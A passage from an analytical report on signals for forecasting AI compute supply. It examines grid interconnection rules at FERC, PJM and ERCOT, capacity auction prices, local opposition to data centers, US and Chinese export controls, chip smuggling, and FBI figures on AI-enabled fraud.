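FERC's orders to grid operators did not go as far as the Trump administration wanted, Sorg and Paullin (2026) report in *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules*. But FERC's David LaCerte said the agency would dictate solutions if the grid operators failed to act, Howland (2026) reports in *6 takeaways from FERC’s data center interconnection decision*.

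Under a separate PJM plan for shortages, large new users would have had to line up extra power or risk being shut off first in an emergency. FERC rejected most of the plan in October because it intruded on state jurisdiction and appeared discriminatory, according to Howland (2026), *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*. PJM could still start a registry of large loads. Fox 32 Chicago's *Feds reject parts of plan aimed at protecting Chicago electricity customers* quotes FERC commissioner David Rosner, who thinks data centers without critical functions should lose power before ordinary customers but wants states to write that rule.

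The immediate effect of the rejection was to spare data centers a condition. It also left open how PJM will ration power if it runs short, which could make state regulators more reluctant to approve new connections.

All six grid operators have since proposed new rules. In its 16 November filing, PJM proposed studying large loads (50 MW or more) and new power plants together in a single 12-month process, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC* (2026). After an initial screening, one full study would replace the current three. Customers could also choose between firm and non-firm service.

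PJM asked FERC to decide within 120 days but expects the first application window to open only in late November 2027. A 12-month study would finish in late 2028, and any required upgrades would follow. The faster process would therefore do little to help data centers due before 2029. The new types of service could help sooner, since PJM wants them to start in March 2027.

### The Texas pause

On 3 August 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centers seeking to connect to the Texas grid. The same day, ERCOT paused Batch Zero, its first group study of large loads, and stopped approving the energization of data centers and crypto mines of 75 MW or more. On 21 September, Abbott told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits for data centers.

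The agency resumed normal reviews on 16 November, but National Law Review found no public sign by 28 November that the grid pause had ended. ERCOT is due to file its audit reports by 10 December, and the state's utility commission plans to discuss them a week later. The election on 3 November may prolong the pause. Abbott lost reelection to Gina Hinojosa, who promised to keep approvals on hold until legislators pass new laws, according to La Nación's *Texas regulators are resuming environmental permits for data centers*.

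Press reports made the pause look larger than it was. TechRadar's *$130 billion worth of AI data center projects were cancelled or delayed* (2026) described it as a pause in the construction of around 1,800 data centers, but that figure counts requests in ERCOT's queue, about 90% of them from data centers. The requests total 474 GW, about five times the grid's record peak (Walton, 2026, *Facing an estimated 474 GW of interconnection requests, Texas hits pause*). The audit covered far fewer projects. *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reported its expected scope in August, and by November 93% of 465 projects had responded to ERCOT.

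ERCOT's own sorting in September gives a better idea of what was at stake.

| Group | Projects | Capacity |
|---|---|---|
| Base load (conditional top tier) | 204 | 66.4 GW |
| Studied load (second tier) | 158 | 127.9 GW |
| Excluded from Batch Zero | 373 | 302.2 GW |

The top tier holds only 13% of the capacity in the table. It would still need power equal to nearly three-quarters of the grid's record peak, so it probably includes phantom demand too.

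Some of the largest projects went ahead anyway. Oracle said on 10 September that six of the eight buildings at Abilene had been delivered, and Epoch AI estimates that the last two came online around 1 November (Kern, 2026, *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase*). SpaceX received an air permit for a $24 billion data center soon after reviews resumed. The Microsoft data center that Chevron will supply with gas power doesn't need the grid.

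The pause did the most harm to data centers of 75 MW or more that were finished, depended on the grid and had not yet received approval to switch on. By 28 November, a site that was ready when the pause began had waited almost four months. The public figures don't show how many megawatts were in that position, which a forecaster needs to know. A four-month pause in a grid study may not delay a project that faces a three-year wait for a turbine.

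### What PJM's auction price can and can't show

The price in PJM's capacity auction shows how scarce power capacity is expected to be about two years ahead. PJM forecasts peak demand for a future year and adds a reserve. Power plant owners then offer capacity, and customers can offer to cut their use. PJM accepts the cheapest offers first and pays them all the same price, set roughly by the last offer needed.

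Suppose PJM needs 100 GW and receives offers of 95 GW at up to $150 per megawatt-day and another 10 GW at $300. It needs half of the expensive capacity, so the price is $300. If new data centers raise the requirement to 110 GW, PJM is 5 GW short and the price rises to the cap, say $325. If they raise it to 120 GW, the shortfall triples to 15 GW but the price stays at $325. (The real auction uses a sloping demand curve instead of a fixed requirement, which doesn't change the effect of the cap.)

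PJM has been in this position for the last three auctions, all of which cleared at the cap.

| Year of delivery, from June | Price per MW-day | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | none |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | about 6,500 MW |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | 6,831 MW |

In the latest auction, held in July 2026, the price fell by 2.5%, but only because the price cap fell. The shortfall grew, so someone who followed the price alone would have wrongly concluded that supply had eased slightly.

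The capacity price was a more useful indicator before it was capped. Total payments to suppliers jumped from between $2.2 billion and $3.9 billion a year to between $14.7 billion and $16.4 billion in each of the last four auctions, according to mestes, who blogs about the electricity grid, in *PJM ONCE AGAIN FAILED TO ACQUIRE THE CAPACITY IT SAYS IT NEEDS*. PJM's market monitor attributes nearly half of the $63.6 billion total for those four auctions to data centers, Howland (2026) reports in *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs*.

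High prices have brought in few new plants. When it announced the July results, PJM (2026) said that new plants and upgrades to existing ones supplied only 525 MW of the capacity it bought. In *PJM capacity prices hit price cap, reserve shortfall grows*, Howland (2026) reports that Julia Hoos of Aurora Energy said the outcome showed that the system doesn't bring new capacity online. The five-year wait for large turbines is another possible explanation, because a developer who ordered one after seeing a high price couldn't have it running by 2028.

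The shortfall is a better signal than a capped price, but it doesn't predict blackouts. The auction secured 138,318 MW, and some regions acquired another 10,864 MW themselves. The total was about 4% below PJM's target, but PJM still expects a reserve margin of 14.7%. The target also depends on expected data center demand, and PJM's 2025 forecast has data centers adding 30 GW to peak demand between 2024 and 2030. The shortfall is less than a quarter of that growth, so phantom demand in the forecast could account for the entire shortfall.

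PJM's next auction, for 2029/30, is scheduled for December 2026 and is the last of four covered by the current price limits. If the limits then expire, the price could jump in the following auction without any change in supply or demand, giving a false alarm to anyone following only the price.

### How trackers count local opposition

Local disputes are about whether a data center may be built at all. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* draws on local media, government filings, petitions and social media up to March 2025. It counts a project as blocked if authorities refuse a permit or the developer withdraws in response to local opposition. It counts a project as delayed if opposition or regulation has disrupted its schedule but the developer is still seeking approval. If a developer withdraws and then proposes something similar nearby,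 the second proposal counts as a separate project, so the first stays in the blocked total.

The six blocked projects in the report were worth about $18 billion, and Tract's project in Goodyear and Buckeye, Arizona, accounted for $14 billion of that. Tract withdrew it in May 2024 and announced a similar one in the Buckeye area three months later, with the mayor's support. So more than three-quarters of the investment that the tracker counted as blocked may only have moved.

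A second tracker, Heatmap Pro, counts cancellations that follow sustained local opposition. The two differ on both the level and the trend.

| Period | Data Center Watch: blocked or delayed | Heatmap Pro: canceled |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $156 billion | – |
| First quarter of 2026 | $130 billion (75 projects) | $130 billion in the first half |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $68 billion (45 projects) | (included above) |
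| Third quarter of 2026 | – | $130 billion |

The figures for 2026 come from Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026), Tom's Hardware, and Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). Heatmap Pro's first-half figure is its total for the year minus the third quarter. McLaren (2026), in *Data center cancellations double*, estimates that $64 billion of investment was halted in the third quarter, about half of Heatmap Pro's figure.

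Heatmap Pro's totals are probably too low, because only about 60% of projects disclose their planned investment. The totals also leave out some projects stalled by the state moratoria in Texas and New York.

Even an accurate dollar total is hard to convert into computing capacity. At $44 billion per gigawatt, $260 billion of cancellations would be about 6 GW. But two of the Virginia projects in Data Center Watch's report are listed at $500 million for 50 MW and $3 billion for 300 MW, or $10 billion per gigawatt, probably because their budgets cover the buildings and leave the chips to the tenants. At that price, $260 billion would be 26 GW. Forecasters should therefore record megawatts wherever a developer or permit discloses them.

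### Turning disputes into data

A useful record of a dispute includes at least the megawatts at stake, the stage the project had reached, the months of delay, and the final result. The table lists these for some of the cases above and a few others from Data Center Watch's report, using dollars where the report gives no megawatts.

| Dispute | At stake | Stage reached | Delay | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
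| Tract, Arizona | $14 billion | rezoning | 3 months to the new announcement | similar project nearby |
| DC Blox, Virginia | 50 MW | planning review | 7 months to a revised plan | smaller project, same site |
| Province Group, Virginia | 300 MW | planning review | 3 months | approved |
| Rock Creek, Texas | $750 million | zoning | 2 months | zoning approved, site plan still needed |
| Diode Ventures, Missouri | $1.5 billion | zoning | – | blocked, town removed data centers from its zoning code |
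| Texas grid pause | up to 66.4 GW in the top tier | study or energization | almost 4 months by 28 November | unresolved |

Multiplying the megawatts delayed by the months lost gives each dispute a sensible weight. Province Group's 300 MW project lost three months, or 900 megawatt-months. A 1 GW campus that loses 18 months would lose 18,000 megawatt-months, 20 times as much. Unresolved cases should stay open in the data, because recording their delay so far as final would make recent disputes look less severe than older ones.

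The delay should also include only the time the dispute added, not months the developer would have spent waiting for a transformer anyway. Data Center Watch itself warns against blaming delays on opposition alone, since utility availability, regulation and market conditions also contribute.

### Do more disputes mean tighter supply?

Disputes could be rising simply because there are more projects. Suppose a state has 200 proposed data centers, of which 20 face opposition and 5 are canceled. The next year it has 400, with 60 opposed and 10 canceled. Disputes have tripled, but the share of projects canceled is still 2.5%.

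US data are good enough for a rough version of this test. Wood Mackenzie's disclosed pipeline grew from 93 GW to 241 GW during 2025, an average of 167 GW. Data Center Watch's $156 billion for the year averages $39 billion a quarter, or about $230 million per gigawatt in the pipeline each quarter. If the pipeline stayed at 241 GW, the rate rose to about $540 million in the first quarter of 2026 and fell to about $280 million in the second.

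The growth in projects explains much of the increase since 2025, but not the surge in early 2026. Single large projects can also cause such swings, as Tract's did. The cancellations Heatmap Pro tracks then reached as much in the third quarter as in the first half of the year, so the second-quarter decline doesn't look like the start of a trend.

Better coverage also explains some of the growth. Data Center Watch found 142 opposition groups in the 28 states examined for its first report. It counted 396 by the end of 2025 and 833 three months later, according to Fortune (2026). Some of the later groups may have existed earlier in states it hadn't examined. The count rose only to 843 in the second quarter of 2026, while the value of disrupted projects fell by almost half. The number of groups is therefore a poor guide to how much capacity is at risk.

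Press attention can't explain everything, though. In an August 2026 poll by Heatmap Pro and Embold Research, 75% of Americans said they would oppose a data center near their home. A year earlier, opinion was roughly evenly split. Governments are also passing binding restrictions. Data Center Watch's *Briefing 09/24/2026* (2026) lists an 18-month moratorium in Santa Fe County, New Mexico, and one through 2031 in Independence County, Arkansas. The Arkansas county had no specific proposal before it, so its moratorium blocks zero megawatts today, but it reduces the number of future sites.

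The evidence supports a real rise in political resistance, but it doesn't show that electricity is getting scarcer. PJM's shortfall and connection times are better measures of that. The resistance hasn't visibly reduced spending yet. Tom's Hardware reports that the largest cloud companies still expected $745 billion of capital spending in 2026.

A region can also be short of grid capacity without a prominent dispute, as Europe shows. According to a supplier's survey, large sites there wait an average of 6.1 years for a connection, which is between Song and colleagues' estimates for Dallas and Virginia. The two sources may define the wait differently, and the supplier sells alternatives to grid power, so it would benefit from reports of long waits. Even so, a forecaster who only counted disputes could easily conclude that grid capacity is scarcer in Texas than in Amsterdam, where the wait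 is four times as long as in Dallas.

### Delayed or moved?

Oracle's New Mexico campus is the clearest case of a dispute that delayed capacity. Because of the fight over a gas pipeline, Knuhtsen and colleagues forecast first power there only in 2029. The Texas pause delayed any finished data centers that were waiting for approval to switch on. In both cases the developer had already committed to a site, so moving would have meant giving up much of its progress.

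Early disputes more often move capacity. Tract found another site, and DC Blox proposed a smaller building on the same land. In Mondaq's *“Large Loads”—Meaning Data Centers—Won’t Wait* (2026), the economists Jeff Makholm and Laura Olive argue that developers have many ways around grid rules, including using off-grid gas power and building in states without regional grid operators. Hill County, Texas, rescinded a one-year ban on data centers in rural areas after a developer sued, TechRadar reports.

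Moving still takes time. Tract took three months just to announce a replacement, which then needed its own approvals. If a project moves and opens a year later, the world gets its compute a year late, even though the county that refused it has lost the project permanently. The trackers count such projects more like permanent losses than delays, so their totals overstate the effect on AI scaling.

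Moving a project also gets harder as more places block data centers at once. Legislators proposed statewide moratoria in 14 states in early 2026, and Maine came within one House vote of passing one. Superior, Wisconsin, adopted a one-year moratorium after Google proposed a data center in neighboring Hermantown, Minnesota. A new moratorium in Texas would be a much bigger test of developers' ability to move, because the projects in ERCOT's top tier would have to wait, find 66 GW of grid capacity elsewhere or build their own power plants.

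## What do successive export controls show?

A developer rejected by one county can build in another, but moving doesn't help if a government bans the sale of the chips. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted exports of AI chips, HBM and chipmaking machines to China in several rounds. China has restricted exports of minerals used in chips, magnets and batteries. The number of rounds is a poor guide to the supply of compute, because a rule that causes a shortage in one country can ease a shortage in another.

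### How a round works

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues the US rules. It can set a technical threshold above which products need an export license, or add a company to the Entity List, its trade blacklist. Exporters apply for licenses, which BIS may review case by case or refuse by default. Chip designers develop products that fall just below the threshold, and BIS then revises the rule to cover them.

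For AI chips, the main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per operation

Nvidia's A100 can do 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is 4,992. The October 2022 rule covered chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia slowed the connections to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the result in China as the A800. A year later BIS dropped connection speed from the test, which ended sales of the A800. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of only about 2,400, but its fast memory made it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too.

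Chip sales to China can therefore fall when a rule takes effect and recover when a redesigned product arrives, so the drop in the first quarter or two may be larger than the rule's lasting effect. The redesigns continue. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* reports that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful product that complies with the rules, at a combined list price of over $35 billion.

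### Four years of rounds

The table shows the main rounds and their status in early December 2026. The official texts for the latest US entries are the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) and *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The dates for China's suspended controls come from The Straits Times' *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* and VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).

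| Start | Country | Measure | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | US | Limits on AI chips and chipmaking machines for China | Nvidia designed the A800 |
| August 2023 | China | Licenses for gallium and germanium | Still in force |
| October 2023 | US | Stricter chip test, also covering Chinese companies' sites abroad | Nvidia designed the H20 |
| December 2024 | US | Limits on HBM and more chipmaking machines | Chinese customers stockpiled HBM first |
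| December 2024 | China | Ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to the US | On hold until 27 January 2027 |
| January 2025 | US | AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips | Never enforced, formally withdrawn in November 2026 |
| April 2025 | US | License requirement for the H20 | US let sales resume in July 2025 |
| April 2025 | China | Licenses for seven rare earths | Still in force |
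| September 2025 | US | Affiliates Rule, extending blacklists to companies at least 50% owned by listed ones | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| October 2025 | China | Controls on five more rare earths, battery materials and some foreign-made goods | On hold until 10 January 2027 |
| January 2026 | US | Case-by-case licenses for the H200 | Some sales, then a halt by November |
| November 2026 | US | Limits on remote access, and licenses for five more countries | In force since 19 November |

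The three US restrictions issued before 2025 have lasted longer than the three issued in 2025. The earlier ones were all still in force a year after they began. Of the 2025 restrictions, the government never enforced the AI Diffusion Rule, let H20 sales resume after about three months and suspended the Affiliates Rule after about six weeks.

This record gives a rough estimate of the chance that the November 2026 rule will last a year. Laplace's rule of succession estimates that chance as (successes + 1) ÷ (cases + 2). Counting all six earlier restrictions gives (3 + 1) ÷ (6 + 2), or 50%. Counting only the three from 2025 gives (0 + 1) ÷ (3 + 2), or 20%. With so few cases, the estimate depends mainly on which rules a forecaster considers comparable. The new rule is probably more likely to last than the 2025 rules were, because Congress is pushing for tighter controls.

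### Renting chips instead of buying them

The November rule concerns a gap in the October 2023 rule, which banned exports of advanced chips to third countries for companies headquartered in China but didn't expressly cover renting out computing time. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). National trade figures would have shown Chinese demand collapsing and Southeast Asian demand booming, although some of the users were the same.

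Chips rented remotely could supply a quarter of China's compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a US think tank, that Singh cites in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*.

Data centers anywhere in the world now need a license to use advanced US chips if they supply more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Running 750 chips takes about one megawatt, a thousandth of the power of a gigawatt campus, based on Newkirk and colleagues' figure of 131 megawatts per 100,000 chips. Linked data centers count together toward the threshold, so an operator can't avoid it by spreading the chips across connected sites. The rule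 exempts systems that recommend products or posts on shopping sites and social media.

Data centers that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a license. If GPU rental prices in Southeast Asia fall sharply around then, it could mean that Chinese customers had to leave. The drop would then be a sign of tighter supply for Chinese developers, even though falling prices normally suggest that supply is loosening.

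### Whose bottleneck?

The investment bank Jefferies and Nvidia disagree about what the November rule will cost the company. Jefferies forecast that it might reduce Nvidia's data center revenue next year by $44–62 billion, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, who was running the company at the time, said the rule would not affect total revenue because many other customers were waiting for chips.

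Both could be right if Jefferies counted lost sales and Kress allowed for their replacement. *Nvidia stops shipping Hopper AI chips to China despite US approval* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Nvidia's data center revenue was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October. At that rate, a loss of $44–62 billion would be 10–14% of a year's revenue. Epoch AI estimates that IT equipment costs $30 billion per gigawatt, so the same amount would equip roughly 1.5–2 GW elsewhere. A US ban that moves this many chips creates a bottleneck for Chinese developers while easing supply for everyone else.

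The relief depends on other buyers having the electricity to run the chips. If grid connections limit those buyers, the rule slows the growth of world compute. The rule can also tighten supply for companies with no connection to China. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licenses for advanced chips, except those destined for US-headquartered companies that meet reporting requirements. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the United Arab Emirates also faces a new license requirement, and that Israeli chip designers can expect immediate disruption unless they already have US approval.

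The H200 shows that a US license isn't enough. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions BIS set after President Trump allowed sales of the chip to approved Chinese customers in December 2025. Among them, shipments to China and Macau couldn't exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use, and the chips had to pass independent tests in the United States. The US government also charged a 25% tariff when the chips passed through the country.

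AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the United States approved sales to ten Chinese companies, but Beijing restricted imports to reduce China's dependence on US technology. About 600,000 H200s ended up in storage in Hong Kong. They could draw nearly 0.8 GW if they were running. Each H200 contains six stacks of HBM, so the stockpile ties up about 3.6 million stacks during a global memory shortage. This is one of the few cases in which a dispute over supplying chips to China has clearly wasted components that developers elsewhere could have used.

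The reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, a figure from two anonymous sources, is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter to October. At an assumed price of $25,000 each, that is about 96,000 chips. The rest may come from earlier quarters or from orders that Nvidia hasn't yet counted as revenue, or the reported figure may be too high.

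### Buying before a rule

The HBM controls of December 2024 show how much a coming rule can distort sales. BIS announced them on 2 December and applied them from 31 December. Samsung shipped an estimated 7 million stacks to Chinese customers that month before the controls closed the market.

Suppose a customer uses 1 million stacks a month, buys 7 million in December and can't buy any more after that. Recorded purchases rise to seven times their normal level and then fall to zero, while use stays at 1 million a month until the stock runs out at the end of June. Extrapolating from December's purchases would give annual demand of 84 million stacks, and extrapolating from January's would give zero. Averaging purchases from December to June gives the correct rate of 1 million a month, but only after the stock has run out.

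Stockpiling also delays the shortage that the rule is meant to cause. Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion column by a former congressman that gives no source for its figures, puts Huawei's shipments of AI chips in China at 572,000 in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier. If each chip needs eight stacks, Huawei used about 4.6 million in those six months, and 7 million would last about nine months at that rate. Even if Huawei had received all 7 million, they couldn't have covered its production from the start of 2025 to mid-2026. If the shipment figures are right, it must have had older stocks or another source of HBM. It was probably too early in 2025 to judge the HBM controls by Chinese chip output.

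Other buyers gained less from the end of Chinese HBM purchases than one would expect from the number of stacks freed. Chinese customers had mostly been buying HBM2E, an older generation that Nvidia's newest chips can't use. Samsung had to switch production to newer memory before the freed capacity could help supply those chips.

A shorter interval between announcement and enforcement leaves buyers less time to stockpile. They had 29 days under the HBM rule but three under the remote access rule, plus 30 days to complete shipments already on the way. Sales figures from around the time of the remote access rule should therefore be less distorted, unless customers guessed that it was coming.

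### Chinese controls on materials

China's power over materials comes mainly from processing. Exame's *China dá mais dois meses de trégua aos EUA* (2026) estimates its share of rare-earth refining at about 70%, while Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) estimates it at over 90%. Gallium and germanium are used in semiconductors, and graphite is used in lithium-ion batteries. Dysprosium and terbium, two of the seven rare earths that have needed export licenses since April 2025, make magnets stronger.

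Banning exports to one country does less damage than restricting them worldwide. Suppose countries outside China use 100 tons of a mineral a year, of which 60 come from China, and the United States uses 30. If China stops selling only to the United States, American buyers can take 30 of the 40 tons produced elsewhere, and other countries can replace those with Chinese supplies. Prices may rise, but there is still enough for everyone. If China instead halves its exports to every country, only 70 tons are available to meet demand for 100.

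China's market share determines how well this works. If 90 of the 100 tons came from China, American buyers could get at most 10 of their 30 tons from other producers. A ban on the United States alone would then leave them 20 tons short unless third countries resold Chinese supplies.

China's October 2025 controls had the widest reach because they covered foreign-made products containing Chinese rare earths. They also covered materials for lithium batteries, so they could affect the solar-and-battery data centers that Newkirk and colleagues found cheapest in most of the United States. China suspended these controls after Trump met President Xi Jinping in South Korea that autumn, and promised general licenses for exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and graphite to US users and their suppliers.

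There is little sign so far that any of these controls has limited AI compute. Manufacturers hold stocks, and chips contain only small amounts of the minerals. The time Chinese officials take to issue licenses is worth watching, since slower approvals can restrict supply without a new rule. A lasting worldwide cut in mineral supply would still be more serious for AI scaling than another US chip ban, because the lost supply would not go to other buyers.

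### How much warning do early signals give?

| Signal | What it suggested | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI Diffusion Rule published, January 2025 | worldwide licensing within months | never enforced |
| Nvidia's warning about lost H20 sales, April 2025 | a lasting loss of Chinese revenue | US let sales resume in July |
| Gain AI Act proposed for the defense bill, 2025 | priority for US chip buyers | lawmakers removed it |
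| US approvals for the H200, from December 2025 | large sales to China | Beijing held back most imports |
| Move to add three chip bills to the defense bill, July 2026 | tighter controls by the end of the year | in the agreed bill on 3 December, awaiting votes |
| US–China truce extended, September 2026 | suspended controls would stay on hold | correct, with about two months' notice |
| Chinese threat of countermeasures, 17 November 2026 | new controls on materials | a longer suspension a week later |

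Only one of the seven signals has clearly proved right, though these are the best-documented cases and not a complete record. Most reflected what a government wanted at the time but did not predict what it would later trade away.

Comment periods are even less useful, because BIS often issues a rule first and asks for comments afterwards. It put the remote access rule on public display on 16 November, enforced it from 19 November and will accept comments until 19 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes some of the rule's provisions as generally expected and others as surprises.

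Earlier statements by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) were a misleading indicator of its rule on remote access. BIS had advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). It had also supported a bill to restrict remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legal powers. A forecaster who waited for that bill to pass would have missed the rule. BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so following BIS alone wasn't enough.

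Company warnings come late for a different reason. Nvidia told investors about the H20 license requirement after the government had told Nvidia. The warning helped predict the next quarter's revenue but gave no advance notice of the rule. In November 2026, Nvidia excluded Chinese data center sales from its forecast, months after Beijing had begun to restrict imports.

Bills give the most notice and are the best current test. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move to attach three bills to the annual defense bill in mid-July. *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (The Korea Times, 2026) reported that the Chip Security Act targets smuggling, the AI Overwatch Act gives Congress more say over advanced chip exports, and the Match Act would press US allies to stop selling chipmaking machines to China.

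The three measures' prospects improved in November because of events that no regulatory calendar could have shown. The Democrats won control of Congress, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang resigned for 11 days over his links to a suspected Chinese spy. Beijing has called the espionage allegations unfounded. On 3 December, Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quoted an AI safety advocate who saw up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* reports that later that day the last lawmaker whose consent was needed agreed to include all three in the defense bill. Congress has passed that bill every year for half a century, so the chance should now be well above 65%.

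The Match Act would work more slowly than a chip ban. China accounts for about 20% of this year's revenue at ASML, the Dutch maker of lithography machines. Losing access to those machines would limit the chips Chinese factories can make in later years and might shorten the wait for some buyers elsewhere.

Expiry dates are the easiest signals to track, but they are not independent of each other. The suspensions of the Affiliates Rule and of China's October 2025 controls both end on 10 January 2027, as does the wider trade truce. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the two suspended controls a 20% chance of returning. If the two were unrelated, the chance of both returning would be 4% (0.2 × 0.2). If both depend on whether the same trade talks fail, the chance is close to 20%. Cassidy Levy Kent's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Until January 2027* (2026) shows how closely the dates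 are linked, reporting that the US and Chinese governments extended the truce to 10 January and BIS then chose the same date for its rule.

### What smuggling can measure

Chip smuggling partly measures unmet demand, because buyers pay for smuggled chips when they want more than they can get legally. It also measures how much compute reaches China despite the controls. A rise in smuggling could come from stronger demand or weaker enforcement, and prices help distinguish the two. If smuggled volumes and chip prices in China both rise, demand is probably growing, but if volumes fall while prices rise, enforcement has probably tightened.

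CNA's source said sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s by the end of October 2026, three times as much as a year earlier. But the worldwide rental price of an H200 rose 160% between January and October, so much of the increase may reflect a global shortage. The gap between Chinese and foreign prices for the same server would measure the controls' effect better than the Chinese price alone.

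Smuggling volumes are much harder to measure. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in 2025 that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000.

Court cases give firmer figures for individual schemes, though these are allegations until proved. US prosecutors allege that people linked to the server maker Supermicro took part in a scheme to divert AI servers to China. The case involves about $2.5 billion of sales. At $300,000 for an eight-chip server, roughly the Chinese price of an H200 server a year ago, those sales would cover about 67,000 chips, or nearly half the central estimate for 2024. Some of the servers may never have reached China, and the sales may span more than one year. Even so, a single case of this size makes the low end of the think tank's range look implausible.

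Investigators also suspect Megaspeed, a data center company in Singapore, of helping to divert Nvidia chips, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has faced criticism for not putting it on the Entity List. Annual counts of such cases are a poor measure of how diversion changes over time, because prosecutors often bring charges long after the shipments and an increase in cases may only reflect an increase in investigators.

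### Do the controls slow Chinese AI?

Chinese companies pay several times last year's price for H200 servers, rent chips abroad and order millions of weaker graphics cards, which suggests that export controls limit their access to advanced chips. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, claimed in November that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Minimax and Ant Group had developed their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, Chinese developers are widely evading the controls but still depend on the chips that the controls cover.

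Opponents argue that the controls helped Chinese rivals by giving them a protected market. The Townhall column compares the controls to a 1998 US law that treated commercial satellites as weapons. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and US companies lost business. The column cites Huawei's rising shipments as evidence that the same thing is happening with AI chips.

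The comparison is imperfect because satellite makers could find the parts they needed outside the United States, while Chinese chip factories also face limits on the machines and HBM they need to expand. Huawei's shipments grew by up to 1.9 times in a year, while the computing power of all AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5 times a year. These figures are inconclusive because one counts chips and the other measures computing power, but they don't show that China is catching up.

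The two sides are partly talking about different periods. Controls can leave Chinese developers with less compute this year and lead China to build a stronger chip industry by the 2030s. Evidence for the first effect is much better because high prices and waiting buyers are visible now. The second effect depends on how much Chinese companies would have invested in their own chips without the controls, and Beijing was already promoting domestic chips before 2022.

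China's import policy makes the effect of the US controls harder to isolate. In July, Beijing told companies they could get permission to buy limited numbers of H200s for training, and asked them to prefer Chinese processors for running models. Total H200 approvals could stay below 200,000. Chinese developers would therefore have fewer Nvidia chips than they want even if Washington approved every sale.

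## What do fraud losses show?

Scarcity encourages fraud as well as chip smuggling. Desperate buyers pay for memory that turns out to be fake, or for chips that never arrive. But "fraud losses" more often refers to the money people lose to scammers who use AI, for instance to clone a relative's voice. A forecaster should track the two separately, because scam losses measure harm from AI, while counterfeit and undelivered parts might show that an input to computing is running short.

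### How much do people lose to AI scams?

The main official figures come from the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). The bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received 22,364 AI-related complaints in 2025, with losses of $893 million, including $632 million from investment fraud. Scammers use chatbots to generate thousands of conversations that look different to each victim, and they promote investments with fake videos of celebrities.

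| 2025 | All complaints | AI-related | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of complaints | 1,008,597 | 22,364 | 2.2% |
| Total losses | $20.9 billion | $893 million | 4.3% |
| Investment fraud | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7.3% |
| Business email compromise | $3.0 billion | $30 million | 1.0% |
| Losses of people aged 60 or over | $7.7 billion | $352 million | 4.5% |

The FBI applies the AI label to any complaint that refers to AI. This misses cases where the victim didn't realize the scammer used AI. In business email compromise, criminals pose as executives or suppliers to redirect a company's payments. Chatbots can write such emails quickly, yet only 1% of losses from this fraud carry the AI label, probably in part because a well-written email gives the victim no reason to suspect AI.

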